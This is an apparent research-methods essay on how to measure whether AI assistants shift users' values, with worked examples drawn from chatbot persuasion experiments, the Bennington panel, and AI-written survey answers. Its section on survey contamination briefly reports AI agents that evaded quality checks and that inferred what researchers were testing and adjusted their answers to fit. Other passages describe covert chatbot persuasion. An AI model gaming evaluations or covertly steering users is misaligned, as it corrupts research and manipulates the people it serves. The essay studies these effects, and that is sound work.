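Regression to the mean can make it look as if everyone is moving toward a moderate position, and an assistant could also cause real movement of that kind. To distinguish the two, researchers can check the spread of scores across the whole group. Real convergence narrows the spread, but regression leaves it unchanged because other people get extreme scores the second time. Researchers can also select people by their scores at the last wave and look back at their scores at the first. Under regression, people who score 6 at the last wave will have averaged about 5.4 at the first, and an assistant's influence could not have produced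 that.

Woessner and Kelly-Woessner (2020) argue in *Why College Students Drift Left* that regression to the mean explains most of the movement in students' political identity. On several issues, however, students moved more uniformly to the left, especially those majoring in the arts and humanities. Regression can't explain a shift in which students at both ends of the scale move the same way, because it pulls both ends toward the middle. Students at liberal arts colleges also moved left in their self-descriptions, which the researchers attribute to their having more liberal peers. A study of assistant users should likewise report change separately for people who started low, in the middle and high on each scale.

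Regression to the mean can change a whole group's average only if the group consists of people whose first scores were unusual. This can happen when people start using an assistant while in an unusual state of mind, as in one version of Lord's paradox. It can also happen when researchers assign treatments based on first scores.

### A case where regression matters

Teng and colleagues, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used the first score in this way. In a Hong Kong laboratory, 53 people rated from 1 to 9 how immoral eight events were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating each event, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. For four events, the chatbot tried to change the rating by discussing the event. For the other four, the control condition, it chatted about something neutral,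 such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight events again.

The chatbot argued that the event was worse than the person thought if their first rating was below 5, and argued for leniency if it was above 5. Successful persuasion would therefore raise low ratings and lower high ones, but so would regression to the mean.

People who returned gave an average first rating of 6.06. The study does not give the correlation between ratings without persuasion, so the table uses assumed correlations of 0.8 for ratings a few minutes apart and 0.6 for ratings two weeks apart. The second value is roughly what *How stable are moral judgments* found for dilemmas rated about a week apart. The ratings come from the 26 people who had at least one event on each side of 5.

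| | First rating | Minutes later: expected from regression | Minutes later: observed | Two weeks later: expected from regression | Two weeks later: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings the chatbot tried to raise | 3.19 | 3.76 | 4.44 | 4.34 | 4.67 |
| Ratings the chatbot tried to lower | 7.49 | 7.20 | 7.10 | 6.92 | 6.97 |

On these assumptions, regression explains a little under half of the immediate rise (0.57 of 1.25 points) and about three-quarters of the immediate fall. After two weeks it explains most of the rise and all of the fall. The calculation is rough. These 26 people gave lower ratings than the others. If their ratings regress toward 5.40, their first average in the control condition, regression alone would lower the high ratings to 7.07 within minutes, slightly below what the researchers observed. But people can remember a rating they gave about five minutes earlier,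 which would raise the correlation above 0.8 and leave less for regression to explain.

The control condition's nearly constant average (5.40, 5.40 and then 5.37) doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because it mixes high and low ratings, whose movements toward the middle cancel out. The same cancellation affects the researchers' overall measure of persuasion. Suppose a person's ratings drift from 3 to 4 on one event and from 8 to 7 on another, without any influence. For events the chatbot argued about, both movements count as persuasion, and the average proportional change is (0.33 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.23. For control events, a rise counts as positive and a fall as negative, so the same drift gives (0.33 − 0.13) / 2 = 0.10.

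In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the control ratings at 5 as well. Over the five-minute chat, ratings changed significantly in both directions when the chatbot argued about the event, but not when it talked about something else. This is good evidence that the immediate shift was not just regression. The arguments may still not have caused it, since people in the control condition talked about another subject, and simply thinking about the event for longer might have changed some ratings.

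The evidence that the shift lasted is weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, high control ratings fell significantly (p = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. They conclude that the persuasion persisted, but the same result would appear if the control ratings had fallen to the same level as the persuaded ones by the two-week follow-up. To test for a lasting effect, researchers would need to compare the whole change from the first rating to the follow-up between persuaded and control ratings that started on the same side of 5.

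A trial can avoid the problem by choosing the direction of the chatbot's argument at random, whatever the person's first rating, so that regression to the mean affects both directions equally. The trial on universal basic income could do this only for people with no view either way. If researchers want the chatbot always to argue against the person's view, they can use one rating to choose the direction and a second, collected before the chat, as the baseline for measuring change. Most of the regression will already have happened between the two ratings.

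### Ageing and public events

Assistant users are younger than non-users on average, and in the German panels values kept changing until about age 40. Suppose that over four years conservation values rise by 0.08 SD among adults under 40 and stay the same among older people. If 60% of users and 30% of non-users are under 40, the average rises by 0.048 SD among users and 0.024 SD among non-users. The difference of 0.024 SD comes entirely from age, but it is more than half the size of the effect that eight weeks of covert argument had on attitudes to universal basic income.

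The sign of this error is that the difference disappears when researchers compare users and non-users within narrow age bands.

Public events such as a recession or a war also change what people care about. Subtracting non-users' change from users' change removes an event's effect only if the event affects both groups equally, which it often doesn't. Many daily users work in offices, so a wave of office layoffs could increase users' concern for security more than non-users', and it would look as though their assistants had made them cautious. Elections also make an assistant's influence hard to isolate, because people's exposure to its political answers peaks just when they also face persuasion from campaigns, relatives and television.

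An event usually produces an abrupt change at one wave. It should also affect non-users in the same occupation or region, and users who never discuss value-laden matters with their assistant. Matching users and non-users on occupation and region as well as age removes much of the error. Researchers can also spread each wave over several months and invite people in random order, so that they can compare people who answered just before an event with those who answered just after. They should keep a dated list of events, including model updates, to check against the results.

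A study that follows a single generation cannot separate the effects of ageing from the effects of events, because everyone in it grows older as the events happen. Researchers who want to measure only the assistant's effect don't need to separate the two, as long as the comparison group has the same ages and lives through the same events. To separate them, researchers can recruit new 25-year-olds at a later wave and compare them with the participants who were 25 at the start.

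### People who leave the study

Attrition, the loss of participants between waves, can change a group's average when nobody in it has changed. Imagine 1,000 users, half of whom score 5 on tradition and half 3, for an average of 4. By the last wave, 80% of the low scorers are still taking part but only 50% of the high scorers are. The average of those who remain is

(400 × 3 + 250 × 5) / 650 = 3.77

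A researcher who compared the two averages would report a fall of 0.23 points. This error can be detected by checking whether people who later left already had different scores at the first wave. Comparing only people who answered both times would remove the error in this case, since none of them changed.

That remedy fails when people leave the study because they have changed. For example, someone whose assistant has led her to distrust institutions may stop answering a university's emails. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 users drop by one point and the rest stay the same, so the true average change is −0.20. If half of the 200 leave, along with a fifth of the others, the average change among the remaining 740 people is −100 / 740, or about −0.14, which understates the true change by about a third.

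Weighting can correct the first kind of loss. Researchers use first-wave answers to estimate each person's chance of staying, then weight each person who stays by 1 divided by that chance. In the first example, each remaining low scorer counts as 1.25 people and each high scorer as 2, which restores the average to 4. Pew Research Center also weights its panel to correct for losses at several stages, starting with people who never responded to the recruitment survey. But weights can use only what researchers have measured, which doesn't include changes after a person's last wave.

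Keeping people in the study is therefore more useful than any correction. Paying participants for every wave helps, as does collecting several ways of reaching each person. Researchers should also avoid recruiting or contacting people only through the assistant, since they would lose everyone who stops using it. At the end, they can offer a much larger payment for a five-minute questionnaire to a random sample of those who left, which shows directly whether leavers changed differently from those who stayed.

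Researchers should also report how different the missing people would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose users who stayed moved 0.05 SD more than comparable non-users, and 35% of each group is missing. For the true difference to be zero, the missing users would have to have moved 0.05 × 0.65 / 0.35, or about 0.09 SD, less than the missing non-users. Comparing people who left with those who stayed is less informative in a small study. Teng and colleagues found no significant difference in first ratings or age between the six people who left and the 47 who stayed, but with only six, even a large difference could have gone undetected.

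### Repeated questions and guessing the purpose

Answering a questionnaire can change later answers. A person asked how important obedience is may think about it for the first time and so answer differently a year later. Others learn to get through the questions faster, or remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which hides real change. The effect should be largest between the first two waves. It should also appear in both users and non-users, so comparing the two groups removes most of it.

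Answering the same survey repeatedly can change people's answers, and a comparison group of non-users won't remove all of this error if being surveyed affects daily users differently. For example, a daily user who finds a question interesting may discuss it with her assistant that evening, so the study causes some of the exposure it set out to measure. Researchers can look for such conversations in the chat histories for the days after each wave. They can also recruit some new people at every wave, matched on age and amount of use, and compare their answers with those of returning participants. If the answers differ, repeated questioning or attrition is probably the reason.

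People change some answers between any two questionnaires, so researchers need to know how much change to expect without the treatment. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with one of three chatbots. Opinions changed among 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 31% of those with a balanced chatbot, and 33% of those whose chatbot agreed with them. Without the last two groups, researchers could easily have attributed the entire 59% to the chatbot's disagreement. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined whether the time between questionnaires alone could explain changes of opinion, and concluded that the conversations caused them.

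Participants may also guess what a study is for and adjust their answers. Someone who realises that researchers want to know whether AI has changed her values may insist that nothing has changed, or report the change she thinks they want. The purpose is fairly obvious when participants rate an event, discuss it with a chatbot and immediately rate it again. Teng and colleagues inferred that their participants were unaware of the influence because the participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a person can like a chatbot and still notice its influence. In the trial on universal basic income, some participants did express suspicion when asked directly about persuasion and bias.

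If a result arises because participants guessed the study's purpose, it should appear mainly among those who guessed correctly, and on questions with an obvious link to AI. At the end, researchers should ask all participants to say in their own words what they think the study was about. It also helps to describe the study truthfully but broadly, as research on people's lives and outlook, and to place the values questionnaire among questions on health, work and leisure. Official records, such as voter registration, offer a further check.

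### When an assistant answers the survey

A user may paste a survey question into an assistant and copy back its reply, or leave the whole questionnaire to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to operate the browser. Non-users do this less, almost by definition. The error is therefore linked to exposure, and it moves users' answers toward the assistant's position, as real influence would.

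Suppose users' values stay the same, but the share who have an assistant answer the survey for them rises from zero in the first wave to 10% in the last. If the assistant's answers average 0.5 SD above the users' own, the average score rises by 0.05 SD. If the assistant's answers also vary less than people's, with an SD of 0.3 compared with 1, the SD of all the scores falls by about 3%. A study would find a shift in the average, a narrower spread and movement toward the assistant. The average would not have changed if 10% had used an assistant in both waves, so the error comes from the practice becoming more common during the study, which is likely as agents become easier to use.

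Estimates of how often people use language models to answer survey questions vary widely. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants said they had used them to help answer open-ended questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) adds that fewer than 10% of the roughly 800 participants, all recruited through the research platform Prolific, did so very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Men, Republicans and college graduates were among the groups more likely to report using them, so the error could also distort comparisons between groups.

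The share in any one survey seems to be lower, at least on Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded copying, pasting and typing in a five-minute survey about drones in mid-2025. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform with long-standing quality problems. Each group had only about 50 people. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that, in the same period, keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants showed about 9% submitting text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them.

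Studies disagree on how often AI agents complete whole surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that evaded standard quality checks. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* then tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 1% or less, except on Mechanical Turk (11–16%), where the responses looked more like those of scripted bots than of AI agents. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some who failed may have been careless humans, who are probably more common online than in a laboratory.

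Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study with the low figures and made the detection tool it used, which outside researchers cannot examine. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members for years. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the point is reasonable. Such tracking does little to protect a values study, though, because the likely source of error is a real, verified participant who has the assistant she uses every day answer the questionnaire.

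Most of the evidence on how these answers differ comes from open-ended questions. Xu and Malkin found that the flagged answers were longer and more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.54, compared with 0.35 among the rest. Flagged respondents also gave different opinions on six of nine multiple-choice questions, but AI may not have caused this difference. Many of them had probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. Only 67% of them passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, although ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tested them. In the keystroke study, flagged participants also answered questionnaire scales less consistently.

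Careless clicking can also look like convergence, because it can move extreme scorers toward the middle of the scale. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that some researchers consider careless people a larger problem than bots. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, warns that even modest contamination can make extreme attitudes look rarer than they are. It is still uncertain how much AI-written answers would distort a values questionnaire, because its items are multiple-choice.

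### Detecting and preventing AI-written answers

AI-text detectors can work well on answers that a model wrote from the question alone. Sepulvado (2025), in *Detecting AI Responses in Survey Data*, says that the research organisation NORC trained a detector on answers from its own panel and from language models, and that it achieved precision and recall above 99%. General-purpose detectors were only 50 to 75% accurate on the same task.

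Agents that imitate a particular person are much harder to catch. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, gave an agent a profile of a real respondent and had it complete the survey as that person. Existing detectors, which judge one answer at a time, did little better than chance. Judging all of a respondent's answers together worked better, because the agents wrote answers of more uniform length, skipped fewer optional questions and rarely replied in only a word or two. When set to flag no more than 5% of humans, this method caught 28% of the agents' surveys.

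The method isn't accurate enough to justify deleting everyone it flags. If agents completed 50 of 1,000 surveys, it would correctly flag 14 of those 50 and wrongly flag about 48 people. Researchers should instead report the results with and without the flagged respondents to see whether the apparent change in values depends on them.

Logging what people do is more reliable than judging their prose, at least when they copy and paste. A values study could include two or three short open-ended questions for this purpose. Even "What's the shape of a red ball?" helped in Xu and Malkin's survey, since 80% of flagged respondents answered with "sphere" or "spherical" and most others said it was round. A study that collects chat histories could also search them for the wording of its own questionnaire.

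Attempts to stop survey respondents from using AI have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific respondents not to use AI, and none were flagged, compared with four of 50 who were not asked, a difference that could be chance. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they got many useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) report that 45% of participants in a pilot copied or pasted. In the main study, they blocked copying and pasting and added other checks, and 4.7% of participants tried to do it. Some people who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers. The researchers also caution that drawing attention to AI can make participants suspicious and change how they behave.

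Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend running a preliminary survey and inviting back only those who answered it well. This suits a long-running panel, but it may exclude impulsive or impatient people, whose values could change differently.

The best safeguard is to have a random subsample of users and non-users answer each wave in front of an interviewer or on a video call. People may present themselves more favourably to an interviewer, but this should affect both groups about equally. If users' values appear to have moved toward the assistant's in the online answers but not in the supervised ones, the assistant probably answered some of the online questionnaires. Agents can also make an experiment's results look better than they are. QS Insights reports that some have inferred what researchers were testing and adjusted their answers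 to fit.

A questionnaire answer given with an AI assistant's help isn't always obviously an error. A woman who consults her assistant before every important decision might consult it about the questionnaire too, and her answer may be a fair guide to how she will act. Researchers can measure both kinds of answer by asking a random half of participants to answer alone and the other half to make up their minds as they normally would. But only the answers people give alone can show whether their own values have changed.

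### Summary of errors and remedies

| Error | How it shows in the data | What removes or reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | High scores fall and low scores rise, but the overall spread stays the same | Two questionnaires at the start; a comparison group with similar starting scores; directions of argument chosen at random |
| Ageing | The difference between users and non-users disappears within age bands | Comparison with non-users of the same age |
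| Public events | An abrupt change at one wave, including among users with no value-laden conversations | Matching on occupation and region; waves spread over months in random order |
| Attrition | People who leave had different first scores, or had begun to change | Payment and persistent contact; weighting; a short paid survey of people who left |
| Repeated questioning | Change mostly between the first two waves; newcomers answer differently | New participants at every wave; a comparison group that answers equally often |
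| Guessing the purpose | Change mainly among people who guessed correctly | A broad but truthful description; a direct question at the end; official records |
| AI-written answers | Users' scores move toward the assistant's position online but not in supervised interviews | Supervised interviews for a random part of the sample; keystroke logs; results with and without flagged respondents |

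## Finding out whether a change lasts

An assistant's influence on someone's values could fade within weeks or last for decades, and researchers who stop measuring when the exposure ends cannot tell which. The longest follow-up comes from Bennington College, where researchers questioned the same women over about fifty years. Experiments have followed AI users for only weeks, so they cannot show whether a change lasts for years.

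### Newcomb's study at Bennington

When Theodore Newcomb joined Bennington in 1934, it was a new women's college in rural Vermont with an experimental approach to teaching. Most students came from wealthy, conservative families, but few of the faculty were conservative. In *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, the political scientist Philip Converse recounts how Newcomb came to see the college as a natural experiment, because students left with very different political views from those they arrived with.

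Newcomb invited everyone who studied there between 1935 and 1938 to take part. His main measure was a scale of political and economic progressivism, covering subjects such as unemployment relief and trade unions. Course notes on a later book about the study, posted under the title *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008), report that students became more liberal as they went through college, whichever year they had entered. According to Converse, the change built up steadily and was largest among the students most involved in college life and most respected by their classmates.

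Newcomb reported that 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, Alf Landon, in the 1936 presidential election, compared with 15% of juniors and seniors. About six in ten parents of students in each group preferred Landon, so the older students did not come from more liberal homes. These figures compare different students, so they would exaggerate how much students changed if conservatives were more likely to leave the college early. Newcomb considered and rejected that explanation.

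Other measures make the change look smaller. According to the same course notes, about 60% of the women from conservative families stayed Republican, while 90% of those from liberal families stayed liberal. These figures are consistent with the election poll, since a student could reject Landon in 1936 and still think of herself as a Republican.

### The women at midlife and in old age

Around 1960, Newcomb went back to women he had studied in the 1930s. Converse describes their views as impressively stable, and equally so whether they had become liberal at college or arrived liberal. About 60% preferred John F. Kennedy to Richard Nixon in the 1960 election. Their order from least to most conservative had lasted too. Of the 33 women who had left college with the least conservative scores, 30 preferred Kennedy, compared with 11 of the 33 with the most conservative scores.

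Newcomb, with the social psychologist Duane Alwin and other colleagues, arranged a third round of interviews in 1984, when most of the women were in their sixties. About three-quarters of them preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan, compared with about a quarter of American women of similar age and education.

That gap of nearly 50 points can't all be attributed to Bennington, because the comparison group had similar schooling but not necessarily similar families, incomes or home towns, and its members had not chosen an experimental college in Vermont. The follow-ups are good evidence that the women's politics lasted, but weaker evidence about where those politics came from. Other research that Edelmann and Vaisey review also found that changes during college tend to last into old age, but researchers still dispute how much of the change college causes.

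### Friends and husbands

Newcomb thought the women's views had lasted partly because of the people they chose to live among. A woman who became liberal at Bennington was more likely to marry a liberal man and make liberal friends, who then gave her little reason to change back. Women who returned to conservative circles were more likely to become conservative again.

This explanation is plausible, because spouses seem to influence each other. In research on Americans who left high school in 1965, couples' party preferences grew closer the longer they were married, and wives moved more than husbands. But the Bennington data can't show how much the husbands influenced the women's views. The women with the firmest liberal views may have been the most likely to marry liberals, and they might have kept those views no matter whom they married.

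A study of civil rights volunteers had a better comparison group. In 1964, the Freedom Summer project sent students to Mississippi to register black voters. The sociologist Doug McAdam later surveyed 212 participants and 118 applicants who had not gone. The two groups had looked similar on their application forms, but *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* reports that the participants were more politically active afterwards and remained so in the long term. The most active were those who stayed in touch with other volunteers. Comparing participants with other applicants removes many of the differences between activists and other people, although the reasons the 118 did not go may also have affected their later lives.

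In a study of assistants, the closest equivalent to the no-shows would be people who subscribed but never used the assistant. Researchers should also record whom participants befriend, marry and work with after their values change, because those people could sustain the change long after participants stop using the assistant. An assistant with a memory could also sustain a change, as the Bennington husbands did. If it learns that a user has come to value independence and starts to agree with her, she may hear little that would reverse the change.

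### Objections to the Bennington evidence

Bennington was small, isolated and unusually united in its politics. Liberal students were more likely to be popular and become leaders, so a newcomer had social as well as intellectual reasons to move left. Few assistant users live in surroundings like that. Newcomb also helped organise student political groups and a teachers' union at the college, so students could easily have guessed which answers he would like. That might have affected their questionnaires in the 1930s, but it is unlikely to explain how they voted in 1984.

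The country's move towards Roosevelt's New Deal was not enough to explain the change at Bennington, because first-years and seniors were living through the same events in 1936 and still disagreed. There is further evidence from Vassar, another women's college. Vassar's *October 19, 1936* (1936) gives the results of a straw poll of 916 students, in which Landon won 60% and Roosevelt 28%, even though the faculty preferred Roosevelt. If half of the student voters were juniors and seniors, and only 15% of those had chosen Landon, as at Bennington, he would have needed 105% of the rest to reach 60%. Vassar's older students therefore cannot have been as liberal as Bennington's, which suggests that the national mood and a faculty that favoured Roosevelt were not enough to produce the change at Bennington.

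Self-selection is harder to rule out. Bennington's first-years were about as Republican as Vassar's students, so the college did not simply attract liberals. But young women who chose a new experimental college over an established one may have been more willing to change their minds, and might have done so at any college.

### Whether young adults change more easily

The Bennington women changed their views between the ages of about 18 and 22, and the study helped inspire the *impressionable-years hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, people's political views are easy to change in late adolescence and early adulthood and much harder to change afterwards. The table compares it with its main rivals.

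| Hypothesis | When views are open to change | What it would mean for assistant users |
|---|---|---|
| Early persistence | Mainly in childhood | Little lasting change in adults of any age |
| Impressionable years | From the late teens to the mid-twenties | Lasting change mostly in young adults |
| Increasing persistence | Less and less with each decade | Smaller effects at 40 than at 25, and smaller still at 60 |
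| Lifelong openness | At every age | Similar effects at 25 and at 60 |

Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested two of these hypotheses in 1989, using panel surveys of American voters conducted between 1956 and 1980. Older people could give steadier answers either because their attitudes change less or because they answer more accurately, so the researchers used a statistical model that separates real change from measurement error. Attitudes were least stable among the youngest adults. Stability then rose sharply and stayed roughly level, as the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts. People aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers because their answers contained more random measurement error.

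Later evidence is mixed. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?*, a study of trust in institutions, cites another analysis by the same two researchers in which attitudes did not become more stable with age after 18. It also cites a Belgian panel in which young people who went on to higher education already differed in political trust at 16 from those who did not. A full test would require following the same people through both adolescence and adulthood, which few studies do.

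*Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* compares an adolescent sample with an adult one. The stability of views on social issues, measured on a scale similar to a correlation between waves, was 0.52 among the adolescents and 0.82 among the adults. The adolescent estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 0.33 to 0.71), but the whole interval is below the adult figure.

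Adults' views can still change. The Youth-Parent Socialization Panel surveyed a national sample of American high-school seniors in 1965 and again in 1973, 1982 and 1997. In all, 935 people answered all four waves, from about age 18 to about 50. Roughly three-quarters of participants remained politically stable. Of those who changed, more moved from liberal to conservative than the other way.

In 1999, David Sears and Carolyn Funk analysed a panel of 1,272 unusually intelligent Americans who had reported their party and ideology up to four times between 1940 and 1977. According to the course notes, the correlation was about 0.80 between consecutive waves and 0.65 over the full 37 years. If every change had been permanent and unrelated to earlier ones, the correlation would have fallen to 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.51, over the three intervals. If every change had been temporary, it would have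 stayed at 0.80. The actual figure is about halfway between these, so some people kept their new views and others returned to their old ones.

Stability doesn't show that people resist influence. As Sears pointed out in 1990, views can also stay the same because nothing puts pressure on them. A 55-year-old whose friends, job and newspaper have not changed for twenty years may have very stable values and still be open to influence from a new adviser she consults every day. Nobody in the old panels had such an adviser, so they can't rule this out.

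### Sampling by age

A study that recruits adults at random could miss an effect limited to the young. Suppose assistants permanently shift people under 26 by 0.10 SD and older people by 0.02 SD, and one adult in eight is under 26. The average shift is then

0.125 × 0.10 + 0.875 × 0.02 = 0.03 SD

If researchers averaged across all adults, they would report a very small effect, although the effect among young adults is more than three times as large. They should therefore oversample people under 26 heavily and report the result for each age band. To describe adults as a whole, they can weight the bands back to their true proportions. Starting at age 16 would be better still, given the Belgian result, but it requires parents' consent.

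The study still needs older participants to test whether values are most open to change in early adulthood, as the impressionable-years hypothesis holds, or remain open throughout life. It also needs to compare users with non-users of the same age. The course notes report that in the Youth-Parent data, trust in other people fell in the early twenties and recovered from the late twenties onwards. Without non-users for comparison, researchers could mistake this ordinary dip for the assistant's influence.

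The young participants should stay in the study into their thirties or beyond. In the Youth-Parent panel, belonging to organisations in high school was also linked to joining them in middle age, and the link grew stronger as people got older. Some influences may therefore appear only when people reach a stage of life where they matter. An assistant's advice about family duty, for example, might have little visible effect on a 20-year-old until her parents need care.

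### How long the effects of AI conversations have lasted

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* randomly assigned the 124 participants in its moral-dilemma experiment to talk with either a model that argued from moral rules or one that argued from consequences.

The scoring method separates two inclinations that a single dilemma confuses. In some dilemmas, a harmful act brings about a better result overall. In others, it does not, so people who judge by rules and people who judge by consequences should both reject it. The method calculates

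reliance on consequences = share rejected when harm does not pay − share rejected when it does

reliance on rules = share rejected when harm pays / (1 − reliance on consequences)

Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful acts that don't improve the overall outcome and 50% of those that do scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on consequences and 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 on rules.

| Difference between the two groups | After the conversation | Two weeks later | Share remaining |
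|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on rules | 0.90 SD | 0.53 SD | 59% |
| Reliance on consequences | 0.98 SD | 0.73 SD | 74% |

These effects are large, and random assignment rules out regression to the mean as the explanation, though it could explain much of the apparent persistence in the chatbot study by Teng and colleagues. The researchers conclude that participants internalised the models' principles. But people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the answers they had reached with the model. New dilemmas at the last wave would have tested whether their general outlook had changed. The experiment also had no group without an AI conversation, so we can't tell how far each model moved people from the views they would otherwise have held.

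The experiment is too small to show that the effect on rules fades faster than the effect on consequences. The researchers suggest that the first faded while the second remained stable, because only the first decline was statistically significant. But both differences shrank, and with about 60 people in each group, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 0.4 SD.

The side experiment on social media was larger and had more follow-ups. Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 4,423 people to a chatbot that argued that social media is good for mental health or to one that gave both sides. While the chatbots were in use, the first group's attitudes were 0.168 SD more favourable than the second group's. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 SD.

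If the effect loses the same proportion every week, its *half-life*, the time it takes to halve, is

3 × ln 2 / ln(0.168 / 0.101) ≈ 4 weeks

If the effect kept halving at the same rate, it would halve about 13 times in a year, to less than 0.0001 SD. But the same two figures would also fit an effect that falls quickly and then levels off, and two measurements aren't enough to tell these patterns apart. For example, if 0.05 SD of the effect were permanent, the rest would only need a half-life of a little over two weeks to fit the figures.

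The researchers asked the same questions in five more waves. In the table, both predictions start from the first two observed figures. The first figure is 0.173 instead of 0.168 because the researchers used a slightly different SD when comparing all seven waves.

| Weeks after the first measurement | Observed effect (SD) | If it fades completely | If 0.05 SD is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
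| 3 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.071 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| 52 | not measured | 0.000 | 0.050 |

Seven waves do not show whether the change fades completely or partly lasts either, because the two predictions never differ by more than 0.025 SD in the first nine weeks and each observed figure has a margin of error of about 0.08 SD. The last figure is closer to the prediction of complete fading, and the figures from weeks 7 and 8 are closer to the prediction of a permanent remainder, but all of them are compatible with both. A single precise measurement after a year would have been more useful than the four between weeks 5 and 8.

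The answers to individual questions suggest caution in concluding that values changed. The effect came mainly from two questions about harm, and the longest-lasting change was in a factual belief. Eight weeks later, people who had talked with the favourable chatbot still agreed less, by about 0.1 SD, that scientists consider social media harmful. Their support for banning under-16s from social media, which is closer to a judgement about what is right, had not changed significantly even at the start. The experiment was not preregistered, and between a third and a half of the original participants were missing from each wave.

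### When small influences add up

A daily user doesn't have one conversation and then stop. Each week may bring a little more influence while the effects of earlier weeks fade. If a proportion *r* of the effect survives from one week to the next, then

effect this week = *r* × effect last week + weekly push

The effect stops growing once the amount that fades each week equals the weekly push. This happens at a level of push / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of the effect that remains after a week. With a half-life of four weeks, *r* is 0.84, so a weekly push of 0.005 SD levels off at 0.005 / 0.16, or about 0.03 SD, and reaches 90% of that level in about 13 weeks. Without fading, the same push would add up to 52 × 0.005 = 0.26 SD in a year.

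| Half-life | After 8 weeks | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.02 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD |
| 1 year | 0.04 SD | 0.19 SD | 0.37 SD |
| No fading | 0.04 SD | 0.26 SD | 1.30 SD |

The covert persuasion trial's result fits any of the three rows, because its confidence interval contains all three figures for eight weeks. The figure of 1.30 SD is not realistic, since the push would presumably weaken as users approached the assistant's position, but a half-life of a year is quite possible for values. Nobody has measured the half-life of a value change, and the four-week estimate comes from attitudes to social media after a brief exposure.

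Even a small permanent effect matters in the long run. If a tenth of each week's influence lasts and the rest has a half-life of four weeks, the temporary part soon levels off at 0.028 SD. The permanent part grows by only 0.026 SD a year, but reaches 0.26 SD after ten years. A follow-up of a few months would correctly find that nearly all of each week's influence fades, but that finding would be misleading about the total change over years.

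### A follow-up that includes people who stop

Few daily users stop, so a study could find the same difference between users and non-users year after year without learning whether it would last without continued use. The difference could be permanent, or it could keep fading while new conversations renew it. This matters because a model update could reverse a renewed effect within months but would leave a permanent one in place.

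To distinguish a lasting change from one that depends on continued use, researchers should randomly assign some people to stop using the assistant, because people who quit by choice are self-selected. Two weeks without it, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, would not be long enough, because a temporary effect with a half-life of four weeks would lose only 29% of its size in that time.

A better design lets everyone keep a working assistant. For the first year, researchers randomly give some people a version that leans towards a particular value and others a neutral version. They then switch a random half of the first group to the neutral version, so only the lean stops. The next table shows what would happen in four cases if the lean had raised scores by 0.10 SD by the time of the switch. All figures are differences from the people who had the neutral version throughout.

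| What is happening | Kept the lean, a year after the switch | Switched, after 4 weeks | Switched, after 13 weeks | Switched, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect fades and use renews it | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| An early effect lasts, and later use adds nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The effect lasts, and use keeps adding to it | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.06 fades with use renewing it; 0.04 lasts and keeps growing | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

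The first two cases are identical among people who kept the lean, so researchers can't tell them apart unless some participants switch. To distinguish the second from the third, researchers also have to keep following the people who did not switch, because the two cases are identical among those who did.

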